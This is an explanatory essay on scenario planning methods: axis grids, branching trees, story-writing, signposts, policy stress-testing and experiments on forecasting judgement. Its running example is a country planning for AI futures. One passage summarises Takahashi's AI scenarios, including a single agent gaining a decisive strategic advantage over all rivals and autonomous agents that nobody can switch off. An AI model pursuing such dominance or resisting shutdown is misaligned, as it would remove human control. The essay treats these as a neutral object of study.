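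Some scenario planners would reject the whole table. In *Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly*, Ramirez, Lang and Peterson (2021) argue that probabilities cannot be used under radical uncertainty and that pretending otherwise can do harm. Planners have long disagreed about this. Hughes recounts how Gordon and Helmer developed cross-impact matrices at RAND, which use the probabilities of individual events to find the most likely combinations, and how an early version was used in a 1966 study for Kaiser Aluminium.

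This is a good objection to treating 0.40 as a measurement. But a team can check whether its axes are correlated without using numbers, by asking its members whether learning that AI had taken off would change their guess about who controls it. If it would, the axes are not statistically independent in the team's own judgement.

The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed grading outcomes by degree of disbelief instead of probability, an approach Wright and colleagues describe as a theoretical basis for intuitive logics. Probabilities have to add up to one, so a fifth world could gain probability only if the other four lost some. Degrees of disbelief have no fixed total, so the country's officials could find three of the corners entirely believable and dispersed takeoff somewhat hard to believe, then add a fifth world without having to change any of those judgements. This suits teams that distrust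 probabilities, although it is less useful to a finance ministry.

### When the grid loses corners

As the link between the axes gets stronger, the mixed corners become less likely. Suppose control became concentrated in 98% of takeoffs and only 2% of slowdowns. Concentrated takeoff and dispersed slowdown would each have a probability of 0.49, the mixed corners would have 0.01 each, and the correlation would be 0.96. The chart would still have four boxes, but the country would in effect face two worlds, because knowing the outcome on one axis would almost settle the other.

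The grid can also lose just one world. If every takeoff concentrated control, and the odds after a slowdown stayed at their original values, the probability of dispersed takeoff would drop to zero. The remaining probabilities would be 0.50 for concentrated takeoff, 0.15 for concentrated slowdown and 0.35 for dispersed slowdown. The correlation between the two uncertainties would be about 0.73, which is high even though only one world is gone.

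Roth and colleagues quote a rule for such cases from a 2011 guide by Wright and Cairns. If the team finds any of the four combinations implausible, the two factors are not independent, and the team should merge them into one axis and take another factor from its list as the second. For the country, the merged axis would run from concentrated takeoff to dispersed slowdown. Security, which scored third, would be the next candidate for the second axis, even though hardly anyone would prefer its insecure pole.

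The rule works well for the country with two nearly empty corners, but badly when only dispersed takeoff is empty. Merging the axes would then also discard concentrated slowdown, which has a probability of 0.15 and which nobody had called implausible. It would be better to keep the axes, cross out one box and write three stories. Roth and colleagues object instead that the third factor can only replace one of the first two, not be added to them. Methods that allow more factors require checking many more combinations for consistency.

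### Branches instead of axes

Sometimes one uncertainty matters only if another turns out a certain way. Suppose the country's second question had been whether the owners of AI that does most cognitive work will share their profits with countries that have lost tax revenue from wages. If AI slows, there will be few such profits to share. The grid would still include two slowdown scenarios, one with sharing and one without, and the writers would have to invent a difference between them.

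A tree handles this better. It splits first on capability, then on profit-sharing only if AI takes off. If the probability of sharing after a takeoff were 0.4, the country would have three possible worlds: a slowdown at 0.50, a takeoff with sharing at 0.20 and a takeoff without it at 0.30. Checking for correlation would not reveal the grid's problem, which is that profit-sharing makes no difference in the half of cases where AI slows down. If every other uncertainty about AI also mattered only after a takeoff, there would be no reason to add a second axis to the slowdown side.

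Takahashi arrived at four AI scenarios this way, starting from six constraints on machine intelligence and considering which future follows if each one holds or fails. Two design constraints concern whether an AI system can act autonomously across many situations and whether it can improve its own structure. Two physical constraints concern how much computation a given amount of energy allows and how quickly an agent can renew its own hardware. The last two concern competition. An agent needs a very large advantage to dominate its rivals, and an agent spread over great distances cannot respond faster than signals can travel.

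The four scenarios, in the order in which the branches lead to them, are:

- Upper bound: designed machines stay below human level and cannot operate without human instructions.
- Ecosystem: autonomous agents spread through society, but limits on their performance prevent any one from becoming dominant. People depend on the network of agents so heavily that nobody can switch it off.
- Multipolar: domination is technically possible, but treaties or other outside factors hold the agents back.
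- Singleton: one agent overcomes or avoids all six constraints and gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi defines as having an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents.

These scenarios would fit badly on a grid. The question of whether one agent will gain a decisive advantage arises only if machines can act autonomously. It doesn't arise in the upper-bound scenario, so a grid of autonomy against dominance would have an empty cell. The multipolar and singleton scenarios develop in mostly the same way. Takahashi suggests that they may diverge only on whether designers can limit autonomous agents' tendency to acquire resources.

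Strictly speaking, Takahashi's chart is a directed graph, not a tree, because more than one route can lead to the same point. Engineers might design a machine with human-level ability directly, or they might fail at that but build one that improves itself until it surpasses people. Neither route ends in the upper-bound scenario.

Branching has its own weaknesses. The order of the constraints affects which distinctions seem fundamental, and the scenarios can overlap. Takahashi acknowledges that the multipolar scenario could count as an ecosystem of superintelligences, differing only in the chance that one of them gains a decisive advantage. The scenarios also focus on what machines can do to one another and include little about wages or votes. The country could not use them without much more work, but they do explain why each world differs from the next, which a two-by-two matrix need not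 do.

### Grid or frames

Two people can agree on every number in the country's table and still disagree about whether to write a story for dispersed takeoff. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) ask in the subtitle of *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* whether the matrix is a "grid or frames", and they contrast two interpretations that planners of the same school use.

If the matrix is a grid, its axes are coordinates, every possible future has a position on them, and the four worlds are regions of one space. An unlikely world is then a region that contains few possible futures. It makes sense to estimate how probable that world is, give it less attention than the others, and redraw the axes if the region turns out to be empty.

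If the corners are frames, each is a way of looking at the same problem. For example, officials might assume for an afternoon that AI has taken off and control is dispersed, and see what they notice about their plans. A corner has to be plausible, but its probability hardly matters. Concentrated takeoff, with a probability of 0.40, could be the least useful of the four if everyone in the cabinet office already expects it.

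In their guide to bad practice, Ramirez and colleagues prefer to treat scenarios as frames, meaning alternative ways of seeing the future context that help an organisation challenge its assumptions. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues write that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". They begin with what they call the ghost scenario, the unspoken picture of the future that an organisation's current strategy assumes.

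One of their cases resembles the country's problem. In early 2025 Unum Limited, a British insurer that provides employee benefits to more than 2.8 million people, examined how AI might affect its market. Its executives largely expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to jobs. Workshop groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates high-skilled jobs or that it displaces jobs widely. They then mapped events that could lead to particular outcomes by 2040, and the maps were combined where they overlapped.

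The resulting scenarios tested two uncertainties, AI's effect on the demand for workers and the level of government intervention. The team kept the ghost scenario and refined three alternatives until each contrasted with it sufficiently, although the two uncertainties could have formed an ordinary matrix. Ramirez and colleagues report that the exercise clarified Unum's strategic decisions, but one of them worked there, so their report is weak evidence that the scenarios improved those decisions. The case does show how a team can select scenarios by how they challenge the ghost scenario.

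Treating the corners as frames is the better way to choose which stories to write. It helps less when the cabinet office has to divide a budget, because a plan that is useful only in dispersed takeoff is worth much more if that world has a probability of 0.40 than if it has 0.10. A team can use the corners as frames in the workshop and return to rough probabilities when it decides what to fund.

### The case for an improbable corner

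Leaving out the unlikely corner would make the country's exercise cheaper and probably more comfortable. But in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire warn that an organisation may concentrate on the scenario it favours or considers most likely. The exercise can then narrow the thinking it was meant to broaden, leaving the organisation more vulnerable to surprises.

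Herman Kahn wrote about nuclear war for a similar reason. As Hughes explains, Kahn argued that people had to consider such unpleasant outcomes seriously to learn which civil preparations would save lives and which diplomatic moves would calm or inflame a crisis. His argument holds even if nuclear war is unlikely, as long as the preparations would matter if war came.

Dispersed takeoff could be instructive in the same way. Because a takeoff would normally favour the leaders, the writer has to explain what stopped them from pulling away. Perhaps freely downloadable models kept pace, a thief published the leader's system, or governments forced the leading companies to license their technology. Each explanation gives the country something to watch for, and the country might have some influence over the last. Shell's planners used their "three-miracles" scenario in a similar way. Concentrated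 takeoff is easier to write, and so less likely to turn up anything the officials had not thought of.

High stakes can also justify the effort spent on an improbable scenario. Suppose that training civil servants to run advanced AI systems themselves costs 1 unit, saves 20 units in dispersed takeoff and saves nothing in the other scenarios. If dispersed takeoff has a probability of 0.10, the expected saving is 2 units, twice the cost. At 0.04, the expected saving would be only 0.8 units, so the scenario may still be worth describing, but the training would not be worth funding.

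This defence does not cover a self-contradictory corner, and relying on it for the others carries a risk. Wright and colleagues note that people who imagine a sequence of events tend to think it more likely than the events' separate probabilities would imply. A detailed and lively account of dispersed takeoff might persuade ministers that a one-in-ten possibility is the future to plan for. If the team has a rough probability for that world, it should print the figure at the top of the story.

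## Writing the four stories and testing plans against them

Each corner of the matrix fixes two facts about 2035 but not how the world got there. *The Futures Toolkit*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, gives workshop participants 80 to 120 minutes to describe the four worlds, including how work, education and politics would differ from today. A story also needs the events that led to that world. *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking* (Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright, 2016) gives the last of the standard method's eight stages as developing the key events, their order, and the "who and why" of what happens.

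### From a corner to a chain of events

The Government Office for Science suggests looking for the events in two groups, with one building a timeline forwards from the present and the other building one backwards from the future. After half an hour, the groups compare timelines. The office's toolkit uses this exercise for futures people want, but it works just as well for futures they fear. An event that appears on only one timeline is worth discussing, because one group may have missed something the ending requires, or the other may have invented something nobody would have a reason to do.

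*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) turns the need for reasons into rules that software can check. An actor's move must serve its own aims, answer another actor's move, or enable a later move that serves those aims. A chance event must affect something an actor later does.

They demonstrate the rules on a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, in which five events are possible: war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, the oil cartel imposes an embargo, the cartel splits, or the importing economy grows. These allow 14 sequences of up to three events, counting the one in which nothing happens. Ten contain a war or a split that no later move depends on, so the software rejects them. Further rules leave two scenarios. In one, war leads to resupply and then an embargo, and in the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.

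The software also checks each sequence as a whole. An embargo requires a united cartel, for example, so the cartel cannot split while the embargo is in force. Given the relations among six countries at the start of 2021 and a limit of five events, the software produced eight scenarios, which included all three wars that broke out among those countries in the next five years. The researchers already knew about those wars and present the result as an illustration, not a test.

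A team can apply the same rules by hand. For each event, the team asks who acted, what they wanted, what made the act possible and what would not have happened without it.

### A sample story

The story also needs a name. The Government Office for Science recommends evocative names with a common theme, and warns against giving the pleasant names to the scenarios the team prefers. This advice is hard to follow, and even the office's own scenarios for a net zero society include "Slow Lane Society" and "Atomised Society". The mid-sized country could call its worlds Express Train (concentrated takeoff), Motorway (dispersed takeoff), Slow Train (concentrated slowdown) and Country Roads (dispersed slowdown), since a railway has few operators and a road has many drivers.

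Here is a short version of Express Train:

> By 2028 two foreign companies leave most of their research to AI, and their systems improve too fast for anyone else to keep up. They keep the strongest versions for themselves and sell weaker ones, so that competitors cannot copy their best work. In 2029 their home government, fearing theft by hostile states, requires a licence for every foreign customer. Banks and insurers in our country lose business to foreign rivals that use AI, so by 2031 they have replaced most of their office staff. Income tax receipts fall. In 2032 the two suppliers raise their prices, knowing that their customers no longer have the staff to manage without them. In 2034 several countries propose a tax on the suppliers' profits, and the home government threatens to withhold licences from any country that introduces one. By 2035 AI does most cognitive work, still for less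 than people used to charge. Many former office workers live on benefits, and our government risks losing access to AI if it taxes the suppliers to pay for those benefits.

The main turning point comes in 2031, after which a bank that dislikes its supplier's terms can no longer go back to using its own staff.

The story leaves out the country's own decisions, such as whether to sign a long-term contract with one supplier, because those belong in the plans that will be tested against it.

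### The price of detail

The country's team gave concentrated takeoff a probability of 0.40. Express Train adds five further steps to that corner: the companies hold back their best systems, their government introduces licences, employers replace staff, suppliers raise prices, and the home government makes its threat. Suppose each step has a probability of 0.8, given everything before it. The probability of all five is then:

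0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The story therefore has about a third of the corner's probability, or 0.40 × 0.33 ≈ 0.13 overall. In the other two thirds of concentrated takeoff, the suppliers might cut prices to win customers from each other, for instance, or their government might never intervene. The four corners cover all possible futures, but if each story contained five steps like these, the four stories would cover only a third of them.

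Each step looks plausible by itself, so readers can easily overlook how much less likely the whole story has become. The writer should keep a detail only if it could change which plan works best. For example, it matters whether customers can still do without the suppliers, but probably not whether the suppliers raise prices in 2032 or 2033.

### Better reasons for what happens

Bradfield and colleagues argue that the causal reasoning goes wrong long before anyone writes a story. Teams often list more than 200 driving forces under headings that draw attention to what is prominent now, then group them by intuition. They consider history mainly through the predetermined elements, the things they expect to stay the same.

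They would add a research stage after the first list. The team would trace the turning points that led to the present, find out what people expected at the time, and work out why they were wrong. It would also consider what would have followed if the expected outcome had occurred, to help show which causes mattered. It would research any new questions this raised before grouping the forces.

The country's team could study how its public bodies came to depend on foreign cloud computing (computers rented in someone else's data centres). Perhaps officials expected to switch suppliers easily, then found they had lost the staff who knew how. That history would support the 2031 turning point in Express Train. If the real obstacle was price, the writer might need a different turning point.

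Some futurists object that history is a poor predictor. Bradfield and colleagues agree, but say that past surprises still show what kinds of causes operate in a system. They also welcome disputes about the past, because people who disagree about why something happened often expect different futures. Their reply is fair, but the paper argues for the research stage without testing it, and the research would take far longer than a workshop. Historical research may also help least with the takeoff worlds, since AI that does most cognitive work has no close precedent.

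Other proposals widen what counts as a cause. Derbyshire and Wright (2017), in *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method*, find that planners concentrate on what Aristotle called efficient causes, the events or actions that start a change. Aristotle also asked what a thing is made of, how it is arranged and what purpose it serves. A writer of Express Train who asks only what started the concentration of control will answer that two companies automated their research. Asking the other three questions brings in the supply of chips and electricity, the licensing rules, and what the companies and their government want.

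*Scenario planning with a sociological eye* (MacKay and Stoyanova, 2016) draws on social theory to add the timing of events and the unintended consequences of people's actions to scenario planning. Both matter in Express Train. Each bank has a good reason to replace its staff, but together the banks give the suppliers the power to raise prices. If the price rise had come in 2029, before the staff left, it might have slowed the process.

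### Drafting stories with generative AI

Many planners now have generative AI write the first draft of their scenarios. In a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts by the World Economic Forum and the OECD, 63% used AI for scenario development, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*. Among private-sector respondents, 93% said they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 53% in the public sector.

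The clearest reported benefit is speed. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce narratives and videos by 40% at Unum, the British insurer, and by 50% at Fazer, a Finnish food company. The estimates come from people who ran or advised on the projects, two of whom worked for the companies. Fazer's planners started with workshop descriptions of 200 to 300 words. They asked the model to make the descriptions more captivating, which does not improve their causal logic, and then to argue for and against their plausibility. Fazer consulted outside experts, and Unum checked the original documents behind the AI's research. Both companies then judged the refined results good enough to show senior management.

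*Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) compared four-hour workshops at three Taiwanese firms. Ten managers at one firm used whiteboards and sticky notes, while 22 managers at the other two used an AI tool.

| Measure | Manual workshop | AI-aided workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating as an efficient use of time | 3.40 | 4.41 |
| Average satisfaction with the insights | 3.80 | 4.27 |
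| Different driving forces listed | 14 | 25.5 |
| Strategic options listed | 7 | 12.5 |
| Scenarios written | 3 | 3 |

All the workshops lasted four hours, so the time rating measures how people felt, not hours saved. Only one firm was in the manual group, so we also can't tell how much of the difference came from the tool rather than the firms. The longer lists of forces are promising but weak evidence, and they need not lead to better stories.

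*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes how ten managers at a Swedish municipal energy and waste company drafted scenarios with ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. The managers chose combinations of trends, and ChatGPT turned them into scenarios while the managers listened to a presentation. The two drafts were similar in style, and both needed revision. They mostly restated the chosen trends as facts about 2045, with few actors and no turning points. They still started useful arguments, for instance over a trend that ChatGPT presented as good but some managers thought was bad. Six managers answered a later survey and tended to agree that ChatGPT had added value. Persson and colleagues conclude that AI should assist with the work rather than do it alone.

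Newer models write far better, but good prose can hide events that don't follow from one another. Abdelwahed and colleagues use explicit rules partly because, they note, AI-written scenarios read smoothly but are often inconsistent. Storytelling may also interfere with a model's judgement of what is likely. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that language models forecast less accurately when the prompt asked for a narrative, even with the same news articles. A team that wants both a story and a probability from a model should ask for them separately.

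Evidence about quality is still thin, since all three workshop reports rely on participants' opinions. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) mention in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* that several papers on AI submitted to their journal's special issue did not get through editing and review.

### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event or figure that would suggest the world is moving towards a particular scenario. A good one is much more likely in that scenario than in the others.

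Suppose the country's team watches how far the best freely downloadable model lags behind the leading companies' systems. It thinks a lag of more than a year by 2029 has a probability of 0.8 in concentrated takeoff and 0.2 in the other worlds taken together. If the team then observes such a lag, the probability of concentrated takeoff should rise from 0.40 to:

(0.40 × 0.8) ÷ (0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.2) = 0.32 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.73

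Rising unemployment among office workers would be weaker evidence of concentrated takeoff, because a dispersed takeoff or an ordinary recession could also cause it. If the chance of seeing it were 0.8 in concentrated takeoff and 0.6 otherwise, observing it would raise the probability of concentrated takeoff only to 0.47.

A signpost also has to appear early enough to act on. If a national computing centre takes four years to build, a warning in 2033 comes too late. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises policy teams to ask what might break a policy, which outside events should trigger a change to it, and how to monitor them. The country could decide now that a lag of more than a year will require the cabinet office to review its AI contracts, since officials may otherwise notice the signpost and do nothing.

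### Wind-tunnelling a plan

Wind-tunnelling means testing a plan against each scenario to see where it fails. The Government Office for Science assigns a group to each scenario and asks it to imagine living in that world. The group marks every policy as robust, redundant or in need of modification, and explains why. The office's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* template (2024) uses "will not work" instead of "redundant". The exercise takes about two hours. In July 2026 the office published five AI scenarios for such tests, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

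The toolkit tells groups not to change a scenario to make a policy work better, but in practice people do. Chermack and colleagues describe González and Heracleous's study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team wrote three scenarios that took account of commercial spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote alternatives that fitted their existing assumptions. The centre later adopted some of the team's ideas, including partnerships with industry.

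A test can also be too vague to affect anything. The same article summarises a study by Wade and colleagues of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies, most of which gave little detail on how the scenarios informed their strategy. Scores make it harder to stay vague, because someone has to defend each number.

Suppose the country is considering three plans: continuing to rely on foreign AI providers, building national computing capacity, and setting up a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. The current approach belongs in the test alongside the two new ones. A matrix in lecture slides by George Wright, a co-author of the paper on history, likewise lists an organisation's current business idea beside its new options.

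The team scores each plan from 0 to 10 for how well it would protect livelihoods and political voice by 2035, after allowing for its cost. These scores are illustrative.

| Plan | Takeoff, concentrated | Takeoff, dispersed | Slow, concentrated | Slow, dispersed | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on foreign AI providers | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Build national computing capacity | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
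| Public fund owning shares in AI firms | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Relying on foreign providers works very well when AI progresses slowly and many suppliers compete, but badly when a few suppliers can dictate terms. National computing is most useful when the country can get strong models to run on it, but looks like an expensive mistake in a dispersed slowdown. The fund shares in the profits of a takeoff but gives the country little say over the technology.

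### Worst cases and regret

One rule is to choose the plan whose lowest score in its row is highest. That plan is the fund, with a lowest score of 5, compared with 4 for national computing and 1 for relying on foreign providers.

This rule doesn't account for the gains lost by choosing a cautious plan. Regret measures that loss as the gap between a plan's score and the best score any plan achieves in the same world. The best scores in the four columns are 5, 7, 6 and 8. Relying on foreign providers scores 1 in a concentrated takeoff, where the best score is 5, so its regret is 5 − 1 = 4.

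| Plan | Takeoff, concentrated | Takeoff, dispersed | Slow, concentrated | Slow, dispersed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on foreign AI providers | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Build national computing capacity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Public fund owning shares in AI firms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The fund has the smallest maximum regret, 3 against 4 for each of the others, so both rules favour it, but neither result is very secure. In Express Train, the home government uses licences as a threat. If it also blocked dividends to foreign shareholders, the fund's score in that world might fall from 5 to 3, and national computing would then have the best worst case. The team should score the fund against two or three other stories in the same corner, which AI can draft with little effort.

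Removing a plan that neither rule would have chosen can also change which plan has the lowest maximum regret. Suppose the cabinet rules out relying on foreign providers, leaving only national computing and the fund. The best score in a dispersed slowdown drops from 8 to 5, and the largest regret becomes 1 for both plans, so the fund loses its advantage. Calculating regret also involves subtracting scores, so a one-point gap has to mean roughly the same thing everywhere on the scale, whereas the worst-case rule needs only the order of the scores.

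### No-regret moves

A no-regret move is an action worth taking in every scenario. None of the three plans qualifies, since each has some regret in at least one scenario. Planners usually apply the term to smaller steps that are better than doing nothing in all four scenarios.

For example, the country could require every public AI contract to let the government take its data and leave at short notice. Suppose the drawbacks of this rule subtract 0.2 points in every world, while its benefits add 1 point in each concentrated world and 0.3 in each dispersed one. The net gain is 0.8 points in a concentrated world and 0.1 in a dispersed one, so the government can go ahead without knowing which world is coming. However, the gain is certain only for the worlds the team considered, and a list of such steps would not settle whether to build the computing centre.

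For larger commitments, the country can sometimes pay to keep a choice open. It could secure a site and a power connection now, and buy the chips only if the lag between leading and downloadable models shrinks. Chermack and colleagues describe a method by Smit and Moraitis that combines scenarios with ways of valuing flexibility and predicting what rivals will do. One application is an airport that expands in stages while demand remains uncertain. Waiting is also risky, since in a takeoff everyone else may want the same chips.

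### Why planners leave out probabilities

The worst-case and regret rules don't use probabilities, which suits the intuitive logics tradition. Bradfield and colleagues rely on an old distinction between risk, where people can work out the odds, and uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for doing so. In their view, treating the distant future as a set of known risks makes it seem more manageable than it is. A probability could also mislead in the country's case, because the same label might refer to a corner with a probability of 0.40 or a story with one of 0.13.

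But a team that omits probabilities still has to decide which worlds to include. Suppose an official proposes a fifth world in which foreign governments confiscate the fund's shares. If the fund scored 0 there and national computing scored 4, national computing would have the best worst case, however unlikely confiscation was. The team would probably reject the fifth world as implausible, which is hard to distinguish from saying its probability is too low to matter, and that rejection would decide which plan wins. A team willing to state its odds could weight each world's scores by its probability and compare the plans' averages.

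## What experiments show about the method's effects

The country's officials spend weeks producing four scenarios, a few signposts and a table of scores, but few researchers have tested whether such work improves judgement. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that an extensive search found only three experiments on how scenario planning affects managerial judgement, all with students.

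Advocates say scenarios make forecasts more accurate, help people imagine more possibilities and improve decisions. Any of these effects can occur without the others. An official who has thought of ten ways AI could shrink the tax base may forecast next year's revenue less accurately than before, if the new ideas distract from the most likely outcome. Signing a contract that lets the government leave its AI supplier at short notice can be a sound decision even if the forecasts behind it were wrong.

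What counts as a scenario also differs between the tests. In most of them, people read a story or imagined some futures, without using axes.

### Confidence

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker tested whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. MBA students forecast figures such as profit margin or market share for strategic issues they chose, and put a range around each forecast to show how sure they were. After using scenarios, they widened their ranges.

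Schoemaker suggests that the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to overrate the odds of a detailed story, offset their overconfidence. A detailed story makes an unusual outcome seem more likely, which widens a range that overconfidence had kept too narrow.

Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow. A range that includes every possible profit margin is no use to a manager. The experiment also had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the question longer.

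Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group and got the opposite result. They had 186 psychology undergraduates read zero, one or two scenarios, then forecast figures such as world population or Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and reading two instead of one did not reduce the effect. This fits poorly with the method's aim of showing people several futures so that they don't trust a single one.

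Phadnis and colleagues ran one-day workshops at three American agencies with experts the agencies had picked to advise on transport investments over the next 30 years. The project's four scenarios came from the two-axis technique, so this is a rare test of scenarios from a matrix. But the experts received the scenarios ready-made, so the results do not show whether a team benefits from arguing about its axes.

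A few days before the workshop, each expert answered a survey on whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. In the morning, each group worked on a single scenario. They watched a video about it, discussed what the region would need, and then used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments and veto the most wasteful. The experts answered the survey again after this session, and a third time after hearing the other groups' conclusions.

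At a state transport department, the experts changed 189 of 343 judgements (55%) between the first survey and the last, yet the number of "highly certain" answers fell only from 158 to 157. At an ocean port, they changed 198 of 285 judgements (about 70%), and average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814. Some judgements became more confident and others less so, and the changes roughly cancelled out.

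These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies wanted to use the experts' advice. A day of discussion without scenarios might have changed as many answers. People also answer the same question slightly differently from one week to the next. Phadnis and colleagues counted a shift of one step in confidence as a changed judgement. The port's survey had seven steps and the state department's had four, which may explain part of the port's higher rate of change.

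### Probabilities and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a more troubling effect in his long study of political forecasters, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the exercise. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. He then split the question into many detailed combinations of separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The experts' probabilities added up to 1 for the simple question, as they should, but to 1.58 on average for the detailed scenarios.

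Tetlock distinguishes "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory, from "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise their probabilities added up to 2.09 instead of 1. They took each scenario seriously, while the hedgehogs tended to dismiss odd possibilities.

Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 does not necessarily correct the distortion. Suppose an expert starts by giving Canada a 0.2 probability of breaking up and a 0.8 probability of holding together. After imagining several routes to a break-up, the expert gives those routes a total of 0.78 and leaves the other figure at 0.8. Dividing by the new sum, 1.58, puts the probability of a break-up at 0.49, more than double the original figure, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. In Tetlock's exercise, the foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs'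 after they adjusted their figures.

According to Econlib (2006), an economics blog, Tetlock ran a similar exercise on Japan's economy, and the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The exercises covered only two topics, so this finding about accuracy depends heavily on luck. If Canada had broken up, the same experts would have looked accurate. The inflated sums are firmer evidence, because probabilities that total 1.58 are wrong whatever happens to Canada.

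Tetlock used branching questions instead of a matrix, and planners who leave out probabilities could reply that he tested something they advise against. This is only a partial defence, because people who read a story will form some idea of how likely it is even if nobody asks. The mid-sized country's team reduced the risk that a story would sway its estimates by settling the probabilities of its four corners before anyone wrote the Express Train scenario.

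A matrix may also distort judgement by putting opposite worlds side by side. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast the demand for products and the level of a stock market index, assuming either the best or the worst case. Those who had also seen the opposite case made more extreme forecasts. This is a mistake, because describing one world does not change what would happen in another. The country's officials might overestimate job losses in Express Train after reading Country Roads, where people keep most of their work.

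Scenario thinking can improve forecasts slightly when people learn to avoid the error Tetlock found. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, including Tetlock, randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario training, which took about 45 minutes, taught people to generate new futures and use decision trees, and warned them against probabilities that add up to more than 1. The probability training taught them to consider how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

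The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens, and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not.

People given scenario training scored better than people given no training, but worse than people given probability training. The table shows scores for questions open for at least a month, as simple averages across people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts and people in teams.

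| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Nearly all the benefit of scenario training came in the first week. Perhaps listing possibilities helps most when forecasters have little news to go on. In the second year, the team kept the probability training and dropped the scenario training.

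This is the strongest test of accuracy because it used random assignment and many questions with known answers. However, the questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so the results may not apply to forecasts for 2035. Also, the training taught general scenario thinking rather than the two-axis method.

### Imagination

Researchers have found it harder to measure whether scenarios widen people's imagination. Chermack and colleagues cite research in which scenario planning broadened participants' views of what mattered and increased trust between them, but those participants did not necessarily imagine more surprising futures.

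*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) describes a controlled experiment based on a simulated intuitive-logics exercise. Participants gave values for extreme outcomes of groups of driving forces, under three conditions that used different words for uncertainty, including "probable" and "plausible". Derbyshire reports that an adapted version of the method helps risk assessors expect surprises. The experiment compared ways of running a scenario exercise, so it does not show whether any such exercise works better than an ordinary discussion.

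To find out whether the matrix widens imagination more than its rivals do, researchers have to apply them all to the same material. Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz tried this in *Roads Less Travelled* (2009), using the matrix and three other methods:

- Causal layered analysis looks beneath events for the worldviews and myths that support them.
- The Manoa method combines the long-run effects of several emerging changes.
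- Scenario archetypes fit the material to recurring patterns such as growth or collapse.

Curry and Schultz concluded that the methods led to different stories and insights, and felt different to participants. This is good evidence that the choice of method matters, and that a team using only the matrix will miss futures that another method would have suggested. It is much weaker evidence for ranking the methods, because in a single exercise nobody can separate the effect of a method from the effects of the facilitator, the topic and the participants. Schultz also had her own views about the matrix, and co-wrote the complaint that it produces a "flatland" of futures.

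A fair ranking would need several groups for each method, and judges who did not know which method produced each story. Five groups for each of the four methods would mean 20 workshops, which may be why such trials are rare.

### Decisions

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports a more direct test of the effect on decisions, an experiment on framing bias with 252 graduate management students. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. For example, a minister might approve a plan described as saving 200 of 600 jobs but reject the same plan described as losing 400. Scenario planning reduced this bias, and it also improved decision quality more than traditional strategic planning tools did.

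The result for decision quality is less impressive than it sounds because, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just completed an elaborate exercise may well feel that they decided better. The reduction in framing bias is more convincing, but framing bias is only one source of bad decisions. Meissner and Wulf had also promoted a scenario-based approach to strategy two years earlier, in the paper that used European airlines as its example.

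Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) used a business game in *Overcoming strategic persistence* so they could see how well people's choices worked. Players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Those who imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. Scenarios helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy.

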